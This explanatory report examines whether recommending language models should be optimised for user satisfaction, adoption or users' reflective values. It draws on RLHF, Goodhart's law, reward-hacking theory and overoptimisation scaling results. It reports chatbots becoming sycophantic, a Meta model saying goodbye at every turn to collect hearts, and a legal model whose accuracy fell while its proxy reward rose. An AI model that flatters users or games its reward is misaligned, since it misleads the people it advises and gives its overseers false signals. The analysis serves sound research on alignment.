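# User satisfaction, adoption or the user's values: what a language model that gives recommendations should be optimised for

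## What a recommending language model is and how it is given a target

A recommending language model is an AI system, of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that suggests what a person should choose or do. It may recommend a laptop, a design for a computer program or whether to leave a job. Often it recommends a pattern, a repeatable way of doing something, such as a study routine that the user may keep for years. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that requests for deeply personal advice had become more common over the previous year.

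Developers need a standard for training such a model and choosing between versions of it. One possible standard is user satisfaction, the user's favourable judgement of an answer or its results. Another is adoption, which means that the user acts on the recommendation by accepting it, carrying it out and perhaps keeping it up. A third is whether the recommendation fits what the user, on reflection, considers important, within limits set by other people's interests. These standards often agree. A good recipe, for example, pleases the cook, gets cooked and does the cook no harm. When the standards favour different recommendations, the advice people get depends on the target, which is the quantity the developer tries to raise.

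### Writing the options instead of ranking them

Automated recommendation is older than chatbots. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes recommender systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, news, streaming and shopping sites, often without any query from the user. The items, such as videos or shoes, already exist, and the system determines who sees them and how high they are ranked.

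The targets of these systems have changed over time. *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a workshop it held for researchers and platform staff, starts this history with GroupLens in the mid-1990s. GroupLens asked readers of internet discussion groups to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted which other posts they would rate highly. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. Too few people rated things, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Feeds now mostly predict a weighted sum of signals such as clicks, comments and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement.

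A recommending language model writes the recommendation itself. The shopping tool that OpenAI released in November 2025 runs on a version of GPT-5 mini that the company trained for shopping. It asks about the budget and who the purchase is for, reads retailers' pages, and after a few minutes produces a buyer's guide with a shortlist, the main differences and the trade-offs. The products already exist, but the model creates the shortlist, gives the reasons and decides what to emphasise. When someone asks for a study plan or advice about a job, the model writes the options too.

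Engineers can raise a feed's score by changing which items it shows or their order. Whatever its target, a language model can also score higher by recommending the same thing in a warmer tone, with a more confident opening, or without mentioning a drawback.

A language model receives a request that states what the user wants, which feeds mostly lack. OpenAI used this to evaluate the shopping model by "product accuracy", the percentage of products in an answer that meet the user's stated requirements, such as price, colour and material. In OpenAI's own testing, the shopping model scored 64%, against 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ChatGPT Search (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The measure covers only fit to the request, so a user may still return a pushchair that meets every stated requirement.

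### How platforms turned outcomes into metrics

Companies have been changing targets that went wrong for longer in feeds than in chatbots. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at cases in which large platforms had modified their recommenders to serve some value, and found a common procedure. Designers first identify an outcome and name it. They then operationalise it by building a procedure for finding instances of it, usually a model trained on examples people have labelled or on behaviour such as survey answers. Lastly, they adjust the system to make the outcome more or less common. They can do this during training, by adding the outcome to the training objective; at launch, by tracking it and preferring changes that improve it; or when serving recommendations, by removing or re-ranking particular items.

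Early recommenders often showed people whatever they were most likely to click. This encouraged clickbait by rewarding attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring "dwell time", the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. These hand-made metrics caught only part of the problem. Flipboard and Facebook later trained classifiers on items that people had labelled as clickbait, and Stray and colleagues report that such classifiers do better than hand-made metrics alone. According to Partnership on AI, early news recommenders had equated "valuable to user" with "user clicked on the headline", but clickbait gets clicks without being valuable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure changes its meaning once it becomes a goal.

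Stray and colleagues criticise the procedure they describe. It is reactive, it handles one problem at a time, and a fix can create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a platform that switches from clicks to time spent in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. Designers are also more likely to address the problems that they and their friends happen to notice. This last weakness is probably worse for recommending models. Anyone who opens an article can recognise a misleading headline, but a bad study plan may show up only in one student's results, weeks later and mixed with everything else that affected them.

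### Four things that people call "what it optimises"

The claim that a chatbot "optimises for engagement" can refer to the reward used in training, the metric the company tracks in product tests, the criterion for release, or how the finished model tends to behave. People often confuse these. OpenAI's account of its failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes all four.

The training reward is the number that training adjusts the model to increase. OpenAI calculates it from many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published statement of how its models should behave, and whether users like them. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

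The company applies the test metric later, once a candidate model looks promising. It runs an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The developer then needs a release criterion to decide whether to ship the model. At the time, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the signals from users in the A/B test were positive. The company has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

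The model ended up with a tendency to flatter, which nobody had chosen as a target, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Before that, the company made a first repair without any training by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This is roughly the chatbot's version of adjustment at serving.

A reward, a test metric and a release criterion are all targets, because in each case somebody chose a quantity or standard and selected for it. The model's tendencies result from that selection and can differ from every target. A company can truthfully say "we do not train on engagement" and still select for it, for example by training ten candidate models without any engagement signal and releasing the one people use most.

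### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The established way to get human judgement into the training reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the three-stage recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as canonical.

A recommending language model starts as a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Engineers therefore first train it on example questions with good answers (around 10,000 at the time) until it replies in the form of an answer.

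Next come the human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage. Engineers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single score. What ties scores to choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

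P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. That loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, so pairs ranked wrongly change the model more than pairs ranked correctly.

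The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives that raters saw". Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. If both answers recommend a poor way to revise, the reward model learns which poor way people prefer.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

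average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that chases its score without restraint can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text. Lambert also derives the ideal solution of this problem: each answer's original probability, multiplied by e raised to the power reward/β, and rescaled so that the total is one. So if one answer outscores another by d, training multiplies the odds between them by e to the power d/β. With a small β, a slight advantage in score turns into near certainty.

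For recommendations, the most important feature of this set-up is that it ends once the answer is scored. The model receives one reward for the complete answer, and in the standard version the answer has no influence on the next prompt. What the user does the following week doesn't affect the reward unless somebody collects that information and builds it into the scores.

In this phase of training, laboratories now use RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as is possible in mathematics and much of coding. A program can also check whether a recommended product is within the user's price limit. It cannot check whether changing careers was wise, at least not by the time the reward has to be calculated, so training for this sort of advice relies heavily on predicted human judgement.

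### Users' reactions in place of paid raters

Paid raters follow written guidelines and judge advice whose consequences they will never face. The people who asked for the advice can also judge it, and Lambert notes that many products now collect their preferences directly, some to train later models and some only to compare existing ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on such a signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a "Love" reaction. They do so for about 0.1% of messages, and the hearts cluster around companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second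 week were 8% higher. This correlation does not show that more hearts would bring people back.

A heart is a yes or no on one message, so there are no pairs to compare with the Bradley-Terry formula. Instead, the team trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart, and made hearts 10% of that set so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from. They also kept two reward models built on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. These had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and the team added the predicted probability of a heart with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

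In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from 0.100% of messages to 0.128%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The classifier was also useful as a release check, since its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside other tests, because on its own it mostly captures a positive tone, and it appeared poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

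One signal thus served as the reward, the test metric and a proposed release criterion. Training on it made the chatbot's tone bubblier and led it to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% when the signal was weighted most heavily. In some conversations, the chatbot said goodbye at every turn.

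### A student asks how to revise

Targets can conflict when, for example, a student asks a recommending model how to revise for an exam. The model could suggest rereading the notes, going through a checklist the night before, or self-testing, which means answering questions from memory. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Recommended pattern | Average rating out of 5 | Students who adopt it | Exam points it adds for adopters | Expected benefit per student advised |
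|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 4.6 | 70% | 2 | 1.4 points |
| Night-before checklist | 4.0 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 points |
| Self-testing | 3.8 | 40% | 8 | 3.2 points |

A developer who judges suggestions by satisfaction will favour rereading, and one who judges them by adoption will favour the checklist. Self-testing has by far the highest expected benefit (the adoption rate multiplied by the gain for adopters), even though most students ignore the advice. Rereading would overtake it only if the adoption rate for self-testing fell below 17.5%. The calculation assumes that students who ignore a suggestion gain nothing from it and that those who follow it would not have done the same thing anyway. It also simplifies by using exam points to measure what the student cares about.

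Training can turn small differences between the ratings in the table into large differences in how often the model recommends each pattern. Suppose the starting model proposes each pattern a third of the time and the average rating is used directly as the reward. With β at 1, the ideal solution from Lambert's derivation proposes rereading 50% of the time and self-testing 22%. With β at 0.2, the shares are 94% and just under 2%, so the model rarely recommends self-testing, the method that helps most, because its rating is 0.8 points lower than rereading's on a five-point scale.

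In a feed, these figures would depend largely on the items, but with a language model they also depend on how the recommendation is worded. A clear paragraph on how to start self-testing might raise its adoption from 40% to 60% and its expected benefit to 4.8 points. A false claim that examiners draw their questions from checklists might also raise adoption of the checklist, but the gain for each student who used it would still be one point. Rewarding adoption alone would reinforce both the clear paragraph and the false claim.

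## What it takes for a target to be coherent

Training can raise almost any number that a developer feeds into it, including the average rating in the revision table, but that doesn't show that the number is a sensible target. In this report, a target is coherent if it meets four conditions: it refers to a definite quantity, it ranks the options consistently, the system cannot raise its score by changing the standard it is judged by, and scores from different users mean the same thing when the developer adds them up.

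### Whose judgement, when and about what

"Students' satisfaction with revision advice" can refer to several different quantities. A student may rate the advice to reread her notes 4.6 out of 5 on the evening she gets it, because it is clear and takes little effort to follow, then rate it 2 after a disappointing exam. She might be rating the wording, the method or her marks, and her teacher might rate all of them differently. Until the developer specifies who gives the rating, when, and what they are rating, two versions of the model can both be "better at satisfying students", and no test can settle which one is.

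Adoption has the same gap. The 70% who adopt rereading could be the students who say they will do it, those who open their notes that evening, or those who are still doing it in week three. A developer can close the gap by choosing a definition. For example, adopting self-testing might mean that the student tests herself at least three times in the fortnight after the advice. That may be the wrong quantity to care about, but people can check it.

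### Consistent rankings

A ranking is transitive if, whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. People can break this rule even when they choose carefully. Suppose a student finds the checklist easiest and self-testing hardest, and always takes the easier of two methods unless it lowers her exam score by more than six points. In the table, the checklist scores one point lower than rereading, so she prefers the checklist. Rereading scores six points lower than self-testing, so she prefers rereading. But the checklist scores seven points lower than self-testing, so she prefers self-testing to the checklist, and her preferences are not transitive.

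Someone can exploit the student's circular preferences with a money pump. She owns a self-testing course and pays £1 to exchange it for a rereading plan, which she prefers. She pays another £1 to exchange that for a checklist, and a third to get the self-testing course back. She preferred what she got in each trade, but she is now £3 poorer and has the course she started with. The usual reply is that a sensible person would foresee the third trade and refuse the first. That foresight protects her better from a trader than from a model that is rewarded for each accepted suggestion and makes one a week. After three suggestions, the model would have recorded three adoptions, and she would be back to her original method with no benefit from the changes.

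A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent. For example, one student might rank the methods rereading, checklist, self-testing, another checklist, self-testing, rereading, and a third self-testing, rereading, checklist. Then two of the three prefer rereading to the checklist, two prefer the checklist to self-testing, and two prefer self-testing to rereading. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent this cycle. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward is the same for methods that differ by up to seven exam points.

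### A standard that the system cannot move

A pupil can get a better mark by learning more or by persuading the teacher to mark more gently. Similarly, a recommending model can get a high rating by suggesting a better way to revise or by convincing the student that a revision session has gone well whenever it felt easy. Rereading feels easy, so students would then rate it higher, although it would still add only two exam points. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a more direct version, in which a teacher improves test results by altering the grades.

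The condition must allow the model to change the student's judgement. If the model explains that self-testing feels less effective than it is, she may rate it higher afterwards, and her judgement will probably have improved. The developer needs a standard that neither an honest explanation nor a flattering one can change, such as her exam marks or the view she held before the conversation. But marks cover only part of what she cares about, and her earlier view may rest on ignorance. Researchers who study preference shifts formally are trying to find a better standard than either.

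Adoption is easier to inflate than a rating the student gives after the exam, because anything that gets her to act raises adoption, including the false claim about checklists.

### Adding up different users

Anna gives rereading 5 and self-testing 2. Ben and Cara, who avoid extreme ratings, both give rereading 3 and self-testing 4. Rereading wins by 11 points to 10. If the developer first stretches each student's ratings so that the lower becomes 0 and the higher becomes 1, self-testing wins by 2 to 1. The raw total is right if Anna cares three times as much about the choice as each of the others, and the stretched total is right if she just spreads her ratings more widely. The developer can't tell which is true from the six ratings alone.

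Scores from reward models raise the same difficulty, since they have no natural zero. To compare several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each one's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged 0. This convention is harmless when everybody is ranking answers to the same prompt, but it cannot establish that a one-point gain for Anna equals a one-point gain for Ben.

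Pooling choices instead of ratings hides the problem. If 70 raters in 100 choose rereading, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, above the alternative. The gap is the same whether the other 30 disliked rereading slightly or failed their exams because of it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe RLHF as compressing diverse, context-dependent values into a single uncalibrated number. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also starts from the point that users may value the same response differently, and takes their aggregate preference as the proper target, which means somebody has to decide how to aggregate.

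Measuring adoption still requires a choice about how much each person counts. Counting every adopter as one gives a student whose university place depends on an exam the same weight as one who is sitting it for practice. A developer can defend equal weights on moral grounds, as people do for voting, but no measurement can justify them. Tailoring every answer to the individual doesn't remove the choice either, as long as one trained model serves everybody and a change that helps one user can make the advice worse for another.

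### Incoherent, undesirable and unmeasurable targets

Whether a target meets these conditions is a separate question from whether anyone should want it. The number of words in an answer is definite, consistent, impossible to shift by persuasion and comparable across users, but it would be a silly target. "Satisfaction over the long run" is attractive but incoherent if it doesn't specify who judges satisfaction and when. Collecting more data will not help until somebody decides what the phrase covers.

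Other targets are coherent and desirable, but nobody can measure them. For example, there may well be a definite difference between what a student understands ten years after asking for advice and what she would have understood had she never asked, but no log can show what she would have understood without the advice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem with contracts, which leave out terms that would cost too much to enforce. It argues that rewards are incomplete for a parallel reason, since engineers can only deploy rewards that their methods can handle. In such cases a proxy is the reasonable response, and the developer has to ask how far it can be trusted.

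### Is every logged number coherent?

Someone might object that coherence is far too easy to achieve to be worth discussing. The argument runs as follows.

1. A target is coherent if it ranks any two outcomes, or ties them, without contradiction.
2. A logged number assigns a real number to every outcome.
3. Real numbers are always in a complete and transitive order.
4. Training can therefore push the logged number up, and there is a fact about which of two models has more of it.
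5. Companies log satisfaction and adoption, so satisfaction and adoption are coherent targets.

The second premise is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a metric as any mapping from states of the world to real numbers. The argument is sound as far as the fourth step, but it proves very little, because a log in which every answer scores 1 also passes. A consistent ranking is enough to satisfy the first premise, even if the model can shift the standard or the sum over users is meaningless.

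The fifth step wrongly infers that if a measure is coherent, the thing it measures must be too. One company logs a thumbs-up on the evening of the advice, and another surveys students after the exam. Both records are coherent and both are called satisfaction, but they may rank rereading and self-testing in opposite orders. Their coherence therefore doesn't show that "satisfaction" is a single quantity. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two functions for this reason: the goal G, which the decision-maker cares about but knows too little to act on, and the metric M, which the decision-maker acts on instead.

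A defender could save the conclusion by defining satisfaction as whatever the company logs, but then there would be no reason to care about it, since people wanted satisfied students before anyone built the button. Part of the argument is still useful. To choose a log, a developer has to decide whose judgement counts and when, which a vague aim of pleasing users never requires.

### Goodhart's law

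The distance between M and G may not matter much while people only watch M, but it matters more once they optimise M. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when somebody puts pressure on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind this.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so the top-rated advice tends to be both good and lucky. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect when both parts are normally distributed. The expected true advantage is the advantage in rating multiplied by

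Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, advice rated two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the mean. Higher ratings still go with better advice, so a developer who selects on them gains, but less than expected. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to deal with, because someone who knows how noisy the metric is can use Bayes' rule to discount it.

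Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Among ordinary study plans, the longer ones may be better, so a reward model trained on them learns to favour length. Training a language model against that reward model then produces plans longer than any the raters saw, and the extra pages make them harder to use.

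Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what made it correlate with the goal. Students who tick off their revision tasks may get better marks because conscientious students do both. If the model nags everyone into ticking boxes, students will tick more of them without getting better marks. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which makes the results of two tests agree less than they used to.

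In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims responds to the metric. The standard example, which may not be true, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A publisher of revision checklists would be doing much the same if it filled the web with pages designed to get its product recommended.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since pure noise doesn't make the relationship between the metric and the goal collapse. The regressional category is still worth keeping because it gives the minimum loss to expect from any imperfect metric.

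How much harm comes from optimising an imperfect metric depends on its rare large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which optimising the metric further becomes useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and that long tails favour the strong law. For study advice, a few answers rated far too highly, perhaps confident and false ones, may therefore matter more than ratings that are usually off by half a point.

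### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward omits things that a person values. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the optimiser raises the reward as far as it can.

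Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Loosely, the first condition is that any large enough change to the world, in whatever direction, must be either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns, given some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete reward eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level.

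Suppose that the reward for a study plan counts exam points and ease of starting but leaves out sleep. Because the day has only 24 hours, time for revision can come out of sleep, and moving an hour raises the reward as long as it gains any fraction of a point. The first hour moved may be worth it to the student, but the fifth is not, even though it still raises the reward. A rule that every plan must leave at least seven hours for sleep would limit the loss, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a disaster.

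Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant, if people can list them. Alternatively, people can keep revising the reward so that it always includes the attributes that currently benefit the person most per unit of resources. Each revision then makes the person better off for a while, provided that the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. That last condition is hard to meet for study advice, because the damage may show up only at the end of term.

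### When a proxy can be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise. It defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as recommending rereading half the time. It calls a proxy and the true reward hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

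Almost no interesting proxy is unhackable. The paper's first theorem covers settings with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all small adjustments to its probabilities. A proxy is unhackable on such a set only if it ranks every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

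A proxy can rank revision methods correctly and still misrank models that recommend a mixture of them. In the revision example, self-testing, rereading and the checklist had expected benefits of 3.2, 1.4 and 0.9 exam points. A proxy that gives them 3, 2 and 1 points puts them in the right order. But it gives 2 points to a model that always recommends rereading and only 1.9 to one that recommends self-testing 45% of the time and the checklist 55% of the time. Students gain 1.4 exam points on average from the first model and 1.94 from the second. The proxy misranks the models because the gaps between its scores aren't proportional to the gaps between the methods' benefits.

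The example also shows how strict the definition is, because a developer who fully optimised this proxy would still end up with a model that always recommends self-testing, which is the best outcome available. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. It means that a bad step is possible, but that step may not occur in training, and the loss may be small if it does.

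Under the second theorem, however, a finite set of policies always has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction: the theorem also needs the assumption that the policies do not all lie on a single line when one plots how often each takes each action in each situation. A company choosing which of ten trained candidate models to release faces a finite set, so an unhackable proxy for that choice will normally exist, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the share of thumbs-up is one.

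Omission can also be harmless in a finite case. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, while a reward that counts only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. Cleaning one room takes no resources away from another, and an uncleaned room cannot get any worse, so the conditions that produce Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result are absent.

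Skalse and colleagues also conclude, with some caution, that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to a person's broader values. This bears on recommending models, which may be given narrow tasks such as raising a student's marks.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

The theorems show that a proxy can mislead, but not how soon it will. In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare answer, which is the worst of the three.

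With these numbers, the ideal solution of the RLHF problem depends on β, which sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. Average true quality is 0.74 before training. It rises to 0.86 when β is 0.03, because training has nearly eliminated the second answer, but drops to 0.55 when β is 0.005, because the bad answer now appears 69% of the time. It approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero. The average proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

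Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall at scale in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

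d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where best-of-n sampling means writing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. These β's describe the curves and have nothing to do with the price of moving. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The team had chosen its formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

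*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted divergence K or log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range the paper tested, raises the square root of log M by only 40%. A developer who wants to optimise much harder therefore needs far more comparisons to do it safely.

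True quality does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, and cites work in which true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal questions, where researchers could check the answers against real solutions. On 84 test questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward went up. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal phrasing. This is a single run, but it suggests that a developer cannot count on the proxy being trustworthy even early in training.

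Gao's team and Aouad's both used a model as the gold standard, so their curves measure how far a proxy departs from that model's labels. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. For revision advice, this second gap could easily be the larger one. A reward model that predicted every student's rating perfectly, with no over-optimisation, would still lead the system to recommend rereading.

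## User satisfaction and what ratings measure

Companies usually record user satisfaction just after an answer. The same user might judge the advice differently while following it, after seeing how it turned out, or when thinking about her life as a whole. A model that does well on one of these judgments can do badly on the others.

### Four kinds of satisfaction

A thumbs-up at the end of an answer records approval. At that point the student has read the advice to reread her notes but hasn't tried it, so she can judge little beyond whether it is clear and sounds sensible. Enjoyment during use is how the conversation or the revision that follows feels at the time. She gives a hindsight rating after seeing the result, for instance a week after the exam marks arrive. Satisfaction with one's life is much broader. *Beyond Likes* (2025), a paper on feedback in social media, describes it as a person's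 cognitive evaluation of their own life. Psychologists often measure it with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks how strongly people agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad an episode feels from moment to moment, summed over its length, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the person judges it to have been afterwards. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in another trial for 60 seconds plus a further 30 in which the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet about two thirds of people chose to repeat the longer one. Their memories mostly reflected the worst and last moments, and the length of the trial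 made little difference.

If u(t) is how the episode feels at time t, then roughly

experienced utility = ∫ u(t) dt, and remembered utility ≈ (u at the most intense moment + u at the end) / 2

Suppose self-testing feels like −2 in every minute of a 40-minute session. The student's experienced utility is −80 and her remembered utility is −2. If the model adds ten minutes of easy questions that feel like −1, her experienced utility falls to −90 but her remembered utility rises to −1.5. She will rate the session higher even though her evening was slightly worse. A recommending model could raise its ratings in a similar way by ending each session with praise.

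A hindsight rating loses detail about how the revision felt, but it can reflect the exam result, which no moment-by-moment record contains. Earlier ratings therefore aren't necessarily better. For most advice, the result matters more than the time spent getting there, but when someone asks what to watch tonight, the main aim is to enjoy watching it.

People can enjoy using a system that doesn't benefit them later, even when it hasn't misled them. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But by day 15, only those who had texted another student reported less loneliness,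 and Sam had done no better than the journal. A company that surveyed mood after each chat would have judged Sam a success. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who found that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, says the relief is temporary.

Lasting loneliness would lower a user's life satisfaction score, but a single piece of advice hardly affects it. Scores on the scale run from 5 to 35. If their standard deviation is 7 points and a month of better advice raises the average by 0.1, a developer needs about 77,000 users in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that survey to compare two versions of a model, but it could not use the scores to reward individual answers, because nobody could tell which answer had changed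 them.

### Book ratings and well-being

A developer could use easily collected ratings in place of broader ones if the two agreed closely enough. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Marker, Lehman and Schwartz, 2026) tested this on books, which suit the purpose because every reader gets the same item and some describe at length what it did for them. The study compared star ratings and the positivity of reviews with the signs of well-being that reviewers expressed.

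Ratings and positive wording correlated only loosely with most facets of well-being. They were more closely related to expressions of immediate pleasure (hedonic) than to enduring ones about meaning or growth (eudaimonic), and theories of well-being differ on how much each should count. Marker and colleagues also linked reviews to the contents of the books. Themes of values and institutions such as religion correlated with expressions of meaning (0.35), and themes of human drives correlated with expressions of accomplishment (0.26). Incivility in a book correlated negatively with well-being (about −0.15).

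The largest of these correlations, 0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The measure of well-being also comes from what people wrote. Readers of religious books may use words about meaning more often, and a reviewer who says that a book changed her life may be living as she did before. The study is therefore better evidence that star ratings leave something out than evidence about which books do people good. Still, if advice resembles books in this respect, a model selected for high ratings would tend to make suggestions that are immediately pleasant.

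### People rate agreement highly

Much of the evidence on what pleases people in a chatbot's advice concerns agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Averaged over general requests for advice and harder cases, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

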